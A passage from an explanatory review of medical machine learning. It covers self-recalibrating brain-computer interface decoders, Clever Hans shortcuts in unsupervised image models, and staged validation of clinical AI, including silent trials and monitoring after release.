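PRI-T failed on recordings with a large drift but removed equally large errors in the simulation. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the user's corrections, which old recordings lack. Suppose a decoder sends the cursor 40° to the left of where the user is pushing. A person watching the screen aims further right, so the cursor's path bends towards the target and reveals it. On an old recording, the same decoder's output always points 40° to the left. The inferred target will then tend to lie to the left as well, and retraining will preserve the error.

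Tests on old recordings can overstate performance as well as understate it. The correlation score is unaffected by a constant push in one direction, but a push as large as the one T5's signals developed within two weeks would make a real cursor almost impossible to control. A struggling user may also produce different brain activity, for example by trying harder or pausing, and old recordings don't contain that response.

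Karpowicz, Ye and colleagues released the FALCON benchmark in 2024 because each laboratory was testing its decoders on its own data in its own way. FALCON collects five datasets of movement and communication tasks. Developers get labelled recordings from some days and, optionally, small amounts of data from later days. The organisers then score the decoder's predictions on recordings that the developers cannot see, which prevents tuning on the test data. SPINT beat CycleGAN and NoMAD on three of these datasets. But FALCON scores predictions on finished recordings, so it cannot measure how well a decoder and its user correct each other.

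### A month of live control

To test PRI-T in live use, Wilson and colleagues had T5 select randomly placed targets on six days spread over four weeks. They compared PRI-T with the factor method and with a decoder whose weights stayed fixed. All three corrected for shifts in the baseline. T5 used them in alternating four-minute blocks so that tiredness or changes in the signals during the day would affect them equally.

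PRI-T was faster than the other two throughout, and its lead was largest on the days when T5's tuning had drifted furthest from its starting point. In the second week, in separate blocks with known targets, the correlation between PRI-T's output and the intended direction was 0.14 (81%) higher than the factor method's. On day 12 the factor method did no better than the fixed decoder.

The result is encouraging, but the comparison was uneven. After every block, PRI-T built on its own latest update, while the factor method always went back to the first day. In the simulations, chaining updates in this way had made the factor method far more robust, so a chained version might have come closer to PRI-T.

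The last two weeks were also a fairly easy test. T5 had no sessions between day 14 and day 28, and by day 28 his brain activity had partly returned to its original pattern. The fixed decoder needed an average of 6.83 seconds per target on day 14 and 3.61 seconds on day 28. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well PRI-T would work after two weeks without use if the signals kept drifting, which could happen when a user falls ill or travels.

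In the PRI-T tests, T5 also relaxed for 30 seconds at the start of each day so that the engineers could reset the cursor's resting speed. The published times leave out the first minute of each decoder's first block, when a strong constant push on the cursor was still wearing off, but a home user would have to sit through that minute.

### Everyday use and a year of writing

Choosing random targets is much simpler than using a computer, so the team tested whether PRI-T could learn from ordinary use. They trained decoders without labels on three sessions of T11's everyday computer use and tested them the same day on tasks with known targets.

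With less than about 20 minutes of data, PRI-T generally did better than RTI. On one of the three days, RTI did slightly better with 20 to 40 minutes. The gap between PRI-T and a decoder trained with known targets shrank with more data but did not close. Giving less weight to moments when the cursor was slow mattered a great deal for T11 but not for T5, probably because T11 was often reading at those moments and not trying to move the cursor.

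This tests the guessed labels but does not show how long the method lasts. The researchers picked sessions in which T11's signals were strong, and he was using a decoder that already worked well. They did not carry the retrained decoder over to the next day.

In the longest demonstration, Fan and colleagues followed T5 for 403 days as he wrote by attempting to move his hand as if holding a pen. Their method retrains the decoder on sentences that a language model has corrected. Accuracy stayed at about 94%, higher than with the other methods in the comparison. The result comes from one man, who also supplied most of the evidence on cursors.

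### Can the recordings reveal that control is getting worse?

An interface used at home has no known targets to check its output against, so it cannot measure its own accuracy directly. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024) presents a substitute called MINDFUL, which scores how much the last 60 seconds of neural activity differ from activity recorded when the decoder worked well.

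The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. For a single quantity with average μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ in the good period, and μ₂ and σ₂ in the last minute, it is

½ [σ₁²/σ₂² + (μ₂ − μ₁)²/σ₂² − 1 + ln(σ₂²/σ₁²)]

The score is 0 if nothing has changed, 0.5 if the average moves by one standard deviation, and 0.81 if the spread halves. The version that worked best used nine quantities: five combinations that summarise the firing rates, the decoded velocity in two directions, and the same velocity 20 milliseconds earlier. With several quantities, the score also reflects changes in how they vary together.

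Pun and colleagues tested the MINDFUL score in two men who kept using fixed decoders, T11 for 142 days and T5 for 28. They measured control error as the angle between the cursor's movement and the true direction to the target. For T11, the median angle per trial averaged 27° in the first three months and 88° afterwards, about what random movement would give. The score's correlation with this error was 0.93 for T11 and 0.72 for T5.

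A correlation of 0.72 means that the score accounts for about half of the variation in the error (0.72² = 0.52). The score was updated every second, but from overlapping 60-second windows in only 15 sessions for T11 and six for T5, so there are fewer independent observations than scores. T5's sessions appear to be the fixed-decoder blocks of the month-long live test, so they do not add evidence from a new person or a new month.

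In principle, the score can miss a serious failure. In the two-channel example, the neuron that switched from right to left did not change the overall distribution, so the score would stay at zero. With many channels, such a switch would usually change how the channels vary together, which would raise the score. In both men, the score tended to be higher when directional tuning was less similar between days, with correlations of about −0.8 between the score and tuning similarity.

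False alarms are the more likely problem in daily life. A reference built from movements in only one direction produced higher scores that generally followed the error less closely. A user who spends ten minutes scrolling down a page might therefore set off an alarm without any drift. For T11, though, a reference taken from ordinary computer use on the first day worked well.

An alarm also needs a threshold, and the two men's scores covered different ranges, from 0 to about 2.75 for T11 and from 0 to about 0.9 for T5. A threshold of 1 would have caught many of T11's bad periods and none of T5's. Pun and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from earlier sessions with known errors and then adjusting it with the user's feedback, which would require labels again. They did not measure how many failures a given threshold would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

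The MINDFUL tests also used only fixed decoders. Some alignment methods work by reducing the same kind of distance that MINDFUL measures, so if alignment settled on the wrong rotation, the score would stay low despite the error.

### Nearly two years at home, with the user supplying labels

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest record of everyday use. The participant, T15, is a man in his forties who is paralysed and can barely speak because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). He has 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. He used the interface for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. From day 281 after surgery, his care partners could connect the system without a researcher present.

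The decoder was not unsupervised. It kept retraining in the background, but on sentences whose correct wording was known:

- **Prompted sentences.** T15 could read out up to 20 sentences from the screen at the start of a day, and he decided how many.
- **Confirmed sentences.** After each sentence in ordinary conversation, he rated the decoded text by looking at a button. The decoder learned from the sentences that he rated as correct.

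T15 estimated that he pressed the wrong button for fewer than 1% of sentences. The researchers could not check this because only he knew what he had meant to say.

The system also tested its own updates continuously in the user's home, using the standard held-out test from supervised learning. It set aside about a third of each day's new sentences at random and trained on the rest, mixed with data from three earlier days. It adopted a new version of the decoder only if that version did better on the sentences it had set aside.

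Accuracy stayed high for the whole period. In tests where T15 repeated sentences from the screen, the best version got more than 99% of words right. In daily use, he rated 53% of sentences as exactly right and 26% as mostly right, and he corrected another 13% himself. Everyday sentences were harder partly because he often ran several together, which creates more chances for a mistake.

The cursor on the same system, by contrast, was updated only when T15 started a calibration task with known targets. The early linear decoder took about 17 minutes of calibration per day. A recurrent network trained on up to 44 earlier sessions cut this to about nine minutes, and T15 usually had control within the first minute. He could then use the cursor without interruption for long periods.

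Those nine minutes are a useful measure of the time an unsupervised method could save. Saving them would help someone who tires easily, but it would not justify using a method that occasionally fails without warning. For speech, glancing at a button once per sentence produces labels with hardly any extra effort, so there is less need to guess them.

Researchers improved the interface's decoder during the study and replaced its design on day 600. One reviewer in the published *Peer Review File* pointed out that the team also supplied periodic updates to the decoders and software. This shows that a supervised, maintained system can work for nearly two years, but it is unknown how long the same decoder would have lasted without maintenance.

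### Three men

The human evidence on recalibration in this section comes from T5, T11 and T15, three participants in the same clinical trial, BrainGate2. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) treats a study of one participant as evidence of feasibility for that person. It calls for longer studies at several centres and for shared benchmarks.

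The three men differ enough for this to matter. T11's fixed decoder worked well for three months, whereas T5's was already poor on day 12. The decoders may explain part of the difference, since T11's was a recurrent network trained on 18 sessions and T5's was a linear model trained on a single day. Wilson and colleagues also consider it possible that T5's signals are unusually unstable. In T15, the strength of each electrode's response to speech stayed broadly similar for more than 18 months on three of his four electrode arrays, although this does not show that each electrode kept responding to the same sounds.

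An unsupervised method that works for T5 may therefore be unnecessary for someone with stable signals and too weak for someone whose signals change faster. A useful trial would compare the method with a decoder trained on many past days and then left unchanged, because that is the simplest alternative and can keep working for months.

### When a decoder learns from its own mistakes

A decoder that retrains on its own guesses can make its errors permanent. This happens faster when more of the guesses repeat what the decoder already does. Suppose drift pushes the cursor another 10° to the left every day, and the decoder retrains each evening. A share *s* of its training labels follow the cursor's direction, and the rest point at the true target. Retraining then leaves roughly a share *s* of the error uncorrected.

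If half of the labels are wrong in this way, the error before each retraining rises to about 20° and stays there, which a user can tolerate. If 90% are wrong, the error keeps growing and passes 90° on day 22. In reality, *s* would not stay constant, because a cursor that is harder to steer reaches fewer targets. The labels would get worse as the error grows, and the final collapse would be faster than the early decline suggests.

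This is why guessing worked well in the simulation when it ran every day but failed when it started from a 60-day-old decoder. Pun and colleagues similarly point out that background recalibration relies on stable performance to produce good labels.

A similar problem arises with text, because a sentence can be fluent but wrong. T15 rated the sentence "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as incorrect. A language model would score it as fairly plausible, and a method that relies on that score would learn from the error.

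When T15 fell asleep with the speech decoder running, it sometimes detected speech and produced nonsense sentences, Card and colleagues explain in the published *Peer Review File*. They counted 3,714 "sentences" from periods when he was probably very tired or asleep, which they identified by the absence of eye-tracking data for at least two minutes, and 139,364 from periods when he was alert. The system learned only from sentences that T15 had confirmed, so it did not train on the nonsense produced while he slept. A method that corrected the nonsense into plausible English and trained on the result would not have this protection.

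### Pausing, undoing and asking the user

The studies suggest several safeguards, although none of them compared a system with a safeguard to one without it.

**Pausing.** A system should stop learning when the recordings are unreliable or the user is probably not trying to do anything. About 2% of T11's trials (34 of 1,840) had lost wireless data or contained implausibly large signals, and the MINDFUL score jumped during them. Pun and colleagues say that these brief jumps should not trigger recalibration, because the relation between brain activity and movement has not changed. A sensible rule would ignore the affected data and recalibrate only if the score stays high. The two-minute limit on missing eye data could be a similar rule for sleep.

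**Undoing an update.** Keeping earlier versions of the decoder allows a system to return to one that worked. T15's system was stricter and used an update only if it improved results on sentences set aside for testing. This check depends on accurate labels. If an unsupervised system tests a new decoder on its own guesses, it will miss any error that affects both the training and the test guesses. A few examples confirmed by the user would be a better test than hours of guessed ones.

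Old decoders also go out of date. Under the simulated drift, a one-day-old decoder is 24° from the current tuning and a two-week-old one is 75° away. Returning to yesterday's decoder may restore the user's control, but returning to last month's probably won't. In that case, the system should prompt the user for a calibration with known targets.

**Recalibration on request.** The user usually notices a failing cursor before any statistic could reveal it, so there should always be a way to ask for recalibration. T15 could open the calibration task at any time from a menu he controlled with his eyes, which worked even when the neural decoder failed. This matters most for people who depend completely on the implant, because they cannot use a failed cursor to click on "recalibrate". ALS may eventually weaken T15's eye control too, as his research team recognises.

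A simpler decoder that hardly drifts can also provide an independent button. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (2023) describes a man with ALS who used a speech decoder for three months without recalibration. His electrodes lay on the surface of the brain. Such electrodes record from many more neurons at once than electrodes inserted into the brain, and their signals tend to be steadier but less detailed. The researchers propose that such a decoder could start the calibration of a more capable but less stable one. A small set of reliable commands, such as "stop", "undo" and "recalibrate", would be enough.

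## Can a model be right for the wrong reasons when it has no labels?

A model without labels can still be right for the wrong reasons. For example, it can rate two chest X-rays as similar because both have text printed on them, and a diagnostic tool built on that model may repeat the mistake for every patient. Testing on held-out cases often misses the problem because the held-out images tend to have the same kind of text.

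### Clever Hans

Researchers call being right for the wrong reasons the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' faces and could not answer without seeing one. In machine learning, the equivalent is a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer on the test data for a wrong reason.

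Most known cases of models being right for the wrong reasons come from supervised learning. In *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Dartmouth Health, a US hospital network, describes models that "predicted" from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a classifier that detected Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings, probably because of differences in how people were recorded.

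Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, looked for the same effect in models trained without task labels. Their preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), describes the experiments in detail.

### Two sources of chest X-rays

The first experiment used PubMedCLIP, a model trained on radiology images and their captions. It turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation. Training moves an image's representation closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Nobody labels the images for a particular task, but people wrote the captions, so the model relies on more human input than a lesion detector trained only on scans.

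Kauffmann and colleagues then trained a simple supervised classifier to detect COVID-19 from these representations. The X-rays came from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) archive, collected between 1992 and 2015, and from a mixed public collection on GitHub.

| Source | Training, COVID-19 | Training, no COVID-19 | Test, COVID-19 | Test, no COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0 | 2,552 | 0 | 45 |
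| GitHub | 272 | 168 | 70 | 25 |

The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on people with and without COVID-19. It classified every NIH image correctly. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was only 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 people without COVID-19 (40%). With so few people, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 20% and 60%.

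The overall score looks less impressive given where the images came from. A classifier that ignored the lungs and called every GitHub image positive would detect all 70 cases, correctly label the 45 NIH images negative, and reach a balanced accuracy of 82%.

### Tracing a similarity back to the image

To find out what the representation relied on, the team used attribution, which divides a model's output among the parts of the input that produced it. Their basic method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), works backwards from the output, splitting each unit's score among the units that fed into it in proportion to their contributions, until the scores reach the pixels.

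A representation has no diagnosis to explain, so the team explained similarity instead. The similarity of two images is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Suppose one number responds to printed text and another to cloudy lungs, and two X-rays have the values (3, 1) and (2, 1). Their similarity is

3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7

and text accounts for six of the seven points. An extension called BiLRP traces each product back to both images at once. The result is a set of lines that connect the pairs of regions responsible for the similarity.

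For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the lines mostly connected printed annotations. This also explains the false positives, because the classifier scores a new image by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. NIH images typically had an annotation in the upper right corner, which counted as evidence against COVID-19. GitHub images of people without the disease had different annotations, so the classifier often misclassified them as positive.

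BiLRP needs only a model and two images. The displayed pairs shared a diagnosis and a source, but the method does not require those labels. By contrast, the 40% false positive rate could be detected only because somebody had recorded each image's source.

### Better images, worse detection

The second experiment concerned factory inspection, but some detectors for brain scans work like the ones it tested. One detector, D2Neighbors, stores photographs of faultless products and scores a new photograph by its squared distance, pixel by pixel, from the most similar stored ones. Kauffmann and colleagues tested it on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. They chose these five from 15 product types because D2Neighbors did well on them, so labels influenced the choice.

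They then changed the software that shrinks the photographs before analysis. The original method kept only some of the pixels, which left a rough grain, while the replacement smoothed neighbouring pixels together. The F1 score, which uses the same formula as the Dice score but counts whole images, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

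Cleaner images can cause a detector to miss defects. Suppose a detector compares a new photograph of each product with a stored one and flags the product if the distance between them exceeds 700 points. Grain in each photograph adds 300 points and a defect adds 200, so a good product scores 600 and a defective one 800. If smoothing then removes the grain from the new photographs but not the stored ones, the scores drop to 300 and 500, and the detector passes both products.

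The team exposed the weakness by combining LRP with frequency analysis. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine, and converted back without loss. Doing both conversions before the image enters the detector leaves its scores unchanged, but lets LRP assign a share of each score to every wave pattern. The real defects showed up mostly in the middle range. Much of the rest of the score came from the finest patterns, such as the grain of the wood and the hairs of a toothbrush. The analysis used only the original photographs, although the team averaged over those known to show defects.

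PatchCore, which raised many more false alarms on 1.5-tesla scans in the brain benchmark, missed more anomalies here. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and from 0.89 to 0.64 for toothbrushes. Upgrading a hospital's image-processing software could therefore make a detector miss more disease, even if the scans look better to radiologists.

### What the repairs recovered

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired the anomaly detectors by blurring every image before training and testing, which removes the fine patterns. They also repaired CLIP, the general image model that PubMedCLIP is based on.

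The team found CLIP's weakness when they trained a classifier on its representations to tell eight kinds of truck apart. Many training photographs of garbage trucks had a logo in the lower left corner. When the team pasted a similar logo into every test photograph, accuracy fell, and 55% of the errors were other trucks labelled as garbage trucks. The team then removed the five groups of units in an early layer that responded most strongly to text.

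| Model | Original images | Changed images | Changed images, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, truck accuracy | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, F1 score | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, F1 score | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The repairs recovered nearly all the lost performance, but they have limits. Removing 20 groups of units instead of five cut CLIP's accuracy to 81.2%, so choosing how many to remove requires labelled images. Blurring works when defects are larger than the grain, but in a brain scan it could erase the smallest lesions. The team reported no repair for the COVID-19 classifier, the medical case.

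Removing one shortcut can also leave others in place. When Dartmouth researchers stopped their knee models from using one irrelevant pattern, the models began using another.

### One representation, many tools

A flawed classifier affects one task, but developers may build dozens of tools on the same flawed representation. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, calls the models that produce these representations a "single point of failure". PubMedCLIP, for example, inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. Unless somebody repairs the underlying model, each team that builds on it would have to find and fix the problem again.

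Microscope images of tissue provide the most extensive medical evidence. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, so each hospital leaves a signature on its images. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models that had learned from such images. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar representations and calculated

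robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

Only one model scored above 1, with a score of 1.2. A simple classifier built on another model, Phikon-v2, identified the hospital with 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

These signatures cause errors. When a classifier based on Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer type, the nearest images that had misled it came from the patient's own hospital more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the tests to 20 models and 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in every model. BIFOLD described a case in which a classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. Corrections applied after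 training reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

### Is the learning method to blame, or the data?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that shortcuts in unsupervised models come less from the data than from the learning method. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and printed words help with that, so training strengthens its response to text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to match different crops of the same photograph, barely responded to the truck logo. But they responded strongly to people holding fish, perhaps because a person in the middle of a photograph is usually enough to match two crops.

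The comparison is suggestive, but CLIP also learned from a different collection of images. The supervised baseline resisted both shortcuts better, but it had an advantage because it had trained on labelled images from ImageNet, the collection that supplied the truck and fish tasks.

The factory experiment is cleaner because it varied the method and kept the photographs the same. The new resizing lowered D2Neighbors' F1 score by 0.19 when the method added up plain pixel differences, by 0.12 with squared differences, and by 0.08 with fourth powers. Higher powers give more weight to a few large differences, such as those from a scratch, and less to thousands of tiny ones.

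The X-ray experiment supports the claim less strongly. Every COVID-19 image came from GitHub, so an image's source was a strong clue to its diagnosis. The team did not train a fully supervised model on the same X-rays, and such a model might have learned the same shortcut.

In other cases the dataset was clearly at fault. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reports high accuracy in classifying tumours even with no information about the tumour itself. The researchers attribute this to radiologists' judgement in choosing the two-dimensional slices. *Content-Based Image Retrieval Using Spatial Layout Information* describes a collection, possibly the same one, that contains the slice where each tumour looked largest and the neighbouring slices.

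The shortcut probably relies on anatomy. Pituitary tumours, for example, grow at the base of the brain, so the slice that shows one best also shows the base of the skull. A classifier could then identify the tumour type from the surrounding structures. This clue is missing in a clinic, where a scan is a full stack of slices and nobody has selected the one that shows the tumour best.

This kind of selection could also mislead a detector that never receives a tumour label. Some developers train on the tumour-free slices of tumour patients. Large tumours are less likely to reach the top and bottom of the head, so a disproportionate share of the "healthy" slices would come from there. The detector might then score a slice from the middle as unusual whether or not it contained a tumour.

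Preparing the images can also add a shortcut. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, trained supervised networks on 990 scans from Alzheimer's patients and 990 from healthy people. Average accuracy was 71.1% on whole-head images and 81.6% after software had removed the skull. On black-and-white versions of the skull-free images, which kept little more than the brain's shape, it was 78.1% to 81.6%. The networks relied heavily on the outline cut by the software.

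A shortcut therefore needs both a misleading clue in the data and a method that picks it up, so changing either one can help. Among the 20 tissue models, larger ones trained on more varied data did best, which suggests that data matter more than Kauffmann and colleagues allow. Models trained on images together with text reports were also among the best, even though matching images with text is what made CLIP sensitive to logos.

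### What attribution can miss

Attribution shows which parts of an image mattered to the model, but a person still has to recognise that something is wrong. A line between two printed labels is easy to judge, but the Alzheimer's result is harder because the disease shrinks the brain and changes its outline. The same highlighted edge could mark real tissue loss or an error by the skull-removal software.

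*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people notice that a model relies on a shortcut. The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend versions of a dog-breed classifier, some of which relied on a planted shortcut. The median rating of the flawed versions was 4 without explanations and 3 with explanations but no warning about possible shortcuts, so people became more doubtful but did not reject the model. Even among participants who were warned, the median fell to 2 only for those using a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance.

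In separate tests on hand X-rays, heat maps could reveal reliance on a visible hospital tag, but they also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it. None of the methods reliably detected reliance on a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP or BiLRP, and their classifiers were supervised. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

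BiLRP is also hard to scale. The 2,992 training X-rays in the COVID-19 experiment make about 4.5 million pairs, and a person could inspect perhaps a few hundred. SpRAy groups similar heat maps so that a reviewer can check one group at a time. But *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy works poorly when features are complex or when very few images lack the shortcut. Those few images matter most because the model fails on them.

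Some shortcuts aren't confined to one part of an image. A hospital's stain colours the whole tissue sample, so a heat map could highlight the tumour cells and look sensible while the model relied on their colour. The pathology researchers measured the problem using records of which hospital supplied each image. Where such records exist, comparing results by hospital is a more direct check than asking a reviewer to spot something odd. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues found in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* that most machine learning studies in medical imaging do not report or test for shortcuts.

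## Which tests should a model pass before it is used?

A model should go through a series of tests that come steadily closer to real use, because each test can miss faults that a later one finds. Several such sequences exist. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, for example, lists six stages, from development on old records to surveillance after release. Unsupervised models need two extra checks at the start, because the developer has no labels that would expose an unlucky training run or a model that adds nothing. The full sequence is:

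1. Repeat the training with other random seeds and samples.
2. Compare the model with a simple baseline.
3. Freeze the model and its threshold, and test them on outside data.
4. Break the results down by patient group and device.
5. Give the model difficult or damaged inputs on purpose.
6. Run it silently on live cases.
7. Study whether it improves decisions or outcomes.
8. Keep monitoring it after release.

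A developer who changes the model during testing has to repeat the earlier tests on new data, because the old test data have influenced the model.

### Repeat runs and a simple baseline

Training a model several times shows whether a result depends on chance. Five runs are usually too few. If one run in ten produces a bad model, all five will look fine 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Chang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also recommends varying how the data are cleaned and prepared, because unsupervised methods are very sensitive to these choices. A model can pass these tests and still be wrong, for example if it relies on the text printed on X-rays in every run.

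Comparing a model with a simple baseline shows whether the model is worth using. The baseline is a brightness threshold for bright lesions, age and ejection fraction for heart patients, the proportional reporting ratio for drug reports, and a fixed decoder with updated average firing rates for a brain-machine interface. It should get the same inputs as the model and the same labelled cases for tuning. A model that only matches its baseline may be accurate, but there is little reason to accept its extra ways of failing. Direct comparisons are rare even among commercial products. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 eye-imaging products, but only ten of the studies compared two or more products.

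### A frozen model, by group and device

Developers should freeze the model's weights, threshold and image preprocessing, and record the version, before seeing any outside data. In the eye-imaging review, only 27% of studies reported the model version, so readers often could not tell whether the tested model was the one on sale.

A model's success at an outside hospital is evidence of how it will perform at similar hospitals. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for prediction models, that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

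A good average can also hide poor results in one group of patients or on one scanner, but splitting the test data into groups quickly leaves few cases in each. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a supervised model that uses ultrasound to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. The paper reported a sensitivity of 100% in girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but only six of the girls' scans came from patients who needed surgery. Even with all six correct, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%.

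### What no failures can prove

If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still believable, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

*p* = 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, a model with no failures in 300 cases could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, so the figure for the girls' kidneys comes from the exact formula.

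The rule is easy to misuse in three ways:

- **Counting the wrong cases.** Only scans with lesions can test whether a detector misses lesions. If 1% of scans contain one, a hospital needs about 30,000 scans to collect 300.
- **Counting the same person repeatedly.** The kidney test had 711 scans from 202 patients. A model that fails on one child may fail on every scan of that child, so the scans are not 711 independent tests.
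- **Counting failures that nobody looked for.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* asks how thorough the search was and how long it lasted. A detector whose cleared scans nobody rechecks will have no recorded misses.

Drug safety is also hard to test because people fall ill without taking the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that even if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 patients were expected to have liver problems even without the drug, so the study also needed a comparison group.

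### Trying to break the model

A stress test identifies the conditions under which a model fails. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for documented tests with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before clinicians see any output.

Tests on simulated or altered data suit unsupervised models because the tester creates the right answer and needs no expert labels. For a lesion detector, the tester can add artificial lesions of known size and contrast to healthy scans, making them smaller or fainter until the detector misses them. For a clustering method, the tester can generate patients with the same averages and correlations as the real ones but no separate groups. If the method still returns five groups, finding five in the real data is weak evidence that they exist. For a drug-safety method, the tester can add a burst of reports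 like one that follows a news story. For a brain-machine interface decoder, the tester can simulate neurons that change which movement direction they respond to most.

Stress tests show which conditions make a model fail, but not how often those conditions occur. Artificial lesions may also be easier to find than real ones.

### Silent evaluation

In a silent evaluation, the model runs on live cases at the site where it will be used, but the people giving care don't see its output. The model's mistakes therefore can't harm patients, and it has to handle whatever data the hospital's systems send it.

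The kidney model had an AUC of 0.90 on held-out images from the original collection. When Kwong and colleagues ran it silently on 523 new images from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, and it classified every kidney as obstructed.

The team suspected that the model performed poorly because the new patients were younger than those in the training set and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEG files before analysis, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

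Because the silent data had guided the repair, the researchers retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on new ones. The AUC was about 0.91, almost the same as in the original test. At a threshold meant to give 90% sensitivity, however, the model wrongly flagged 46% to 48% of unobstructed kidneys, depending on the version, compared with 31% in the original test. Clinicians would have had about 50% more false alarms.

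Silent evaluation can also give an estimate of how many alarms staff will face, as *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out. Finding missed cases is harder, because routine care may miss the same lesions as the model. To check for them, a radiologist can reread a random sample of the scans the model cleared. If 300 rereadings reveal no lesion, up to 1% of the cleared scans could still contain one, or 100 patients among 10,000.

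*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and included 75. Most of the 75 reported measures such as the AUC, but far fewer described checking the model's output against the clinical truth on site. Silent trials have no formal guidelines yet. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that an international project called CANAIRI is developing some, and that its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory.

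Silent evaluation works less well for a brain-machine interface because the user can't react to the decoder's errors, just as in tests on old recordings. Researchers can use it to rule out a decoder that fails badly, but they then need to test any remaining decoder in short live sessions, with an easy way to switch back to the old one.

### Does anyone benefit?

Once clinicians see the output, their response matters as much as the model's accuracy. They may ignore correct alarms or accept wrong ones. If they nearly always agree with the model, it may be reliable, or they may have stopped checking.

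The best way to find out whether a tool improves care is to randomise patients, or whole departments, to care with or without it. For a lesion detector, useful outcomes include the time to treatment, lesions discovered later and unnecessary follow-up scans. Such trials are feasible. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found 86, of which 70 reported a positive main result. That share is high enough to suspect that some disappointing trials were never published.

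Few trials measure what happens to patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. Their search relied on public registries and could have missed some studies, but not enough to explain so large a gap.

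### Monitoring after release

An unchanged model can get worse as the hospital around it changes. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody altered the models or their thresholds, yet all four became less accurate. The AUC of the system that used CT and MRI scans fell from 0.86 before release to 0.83 in the first six months and 0.79 afterwards.

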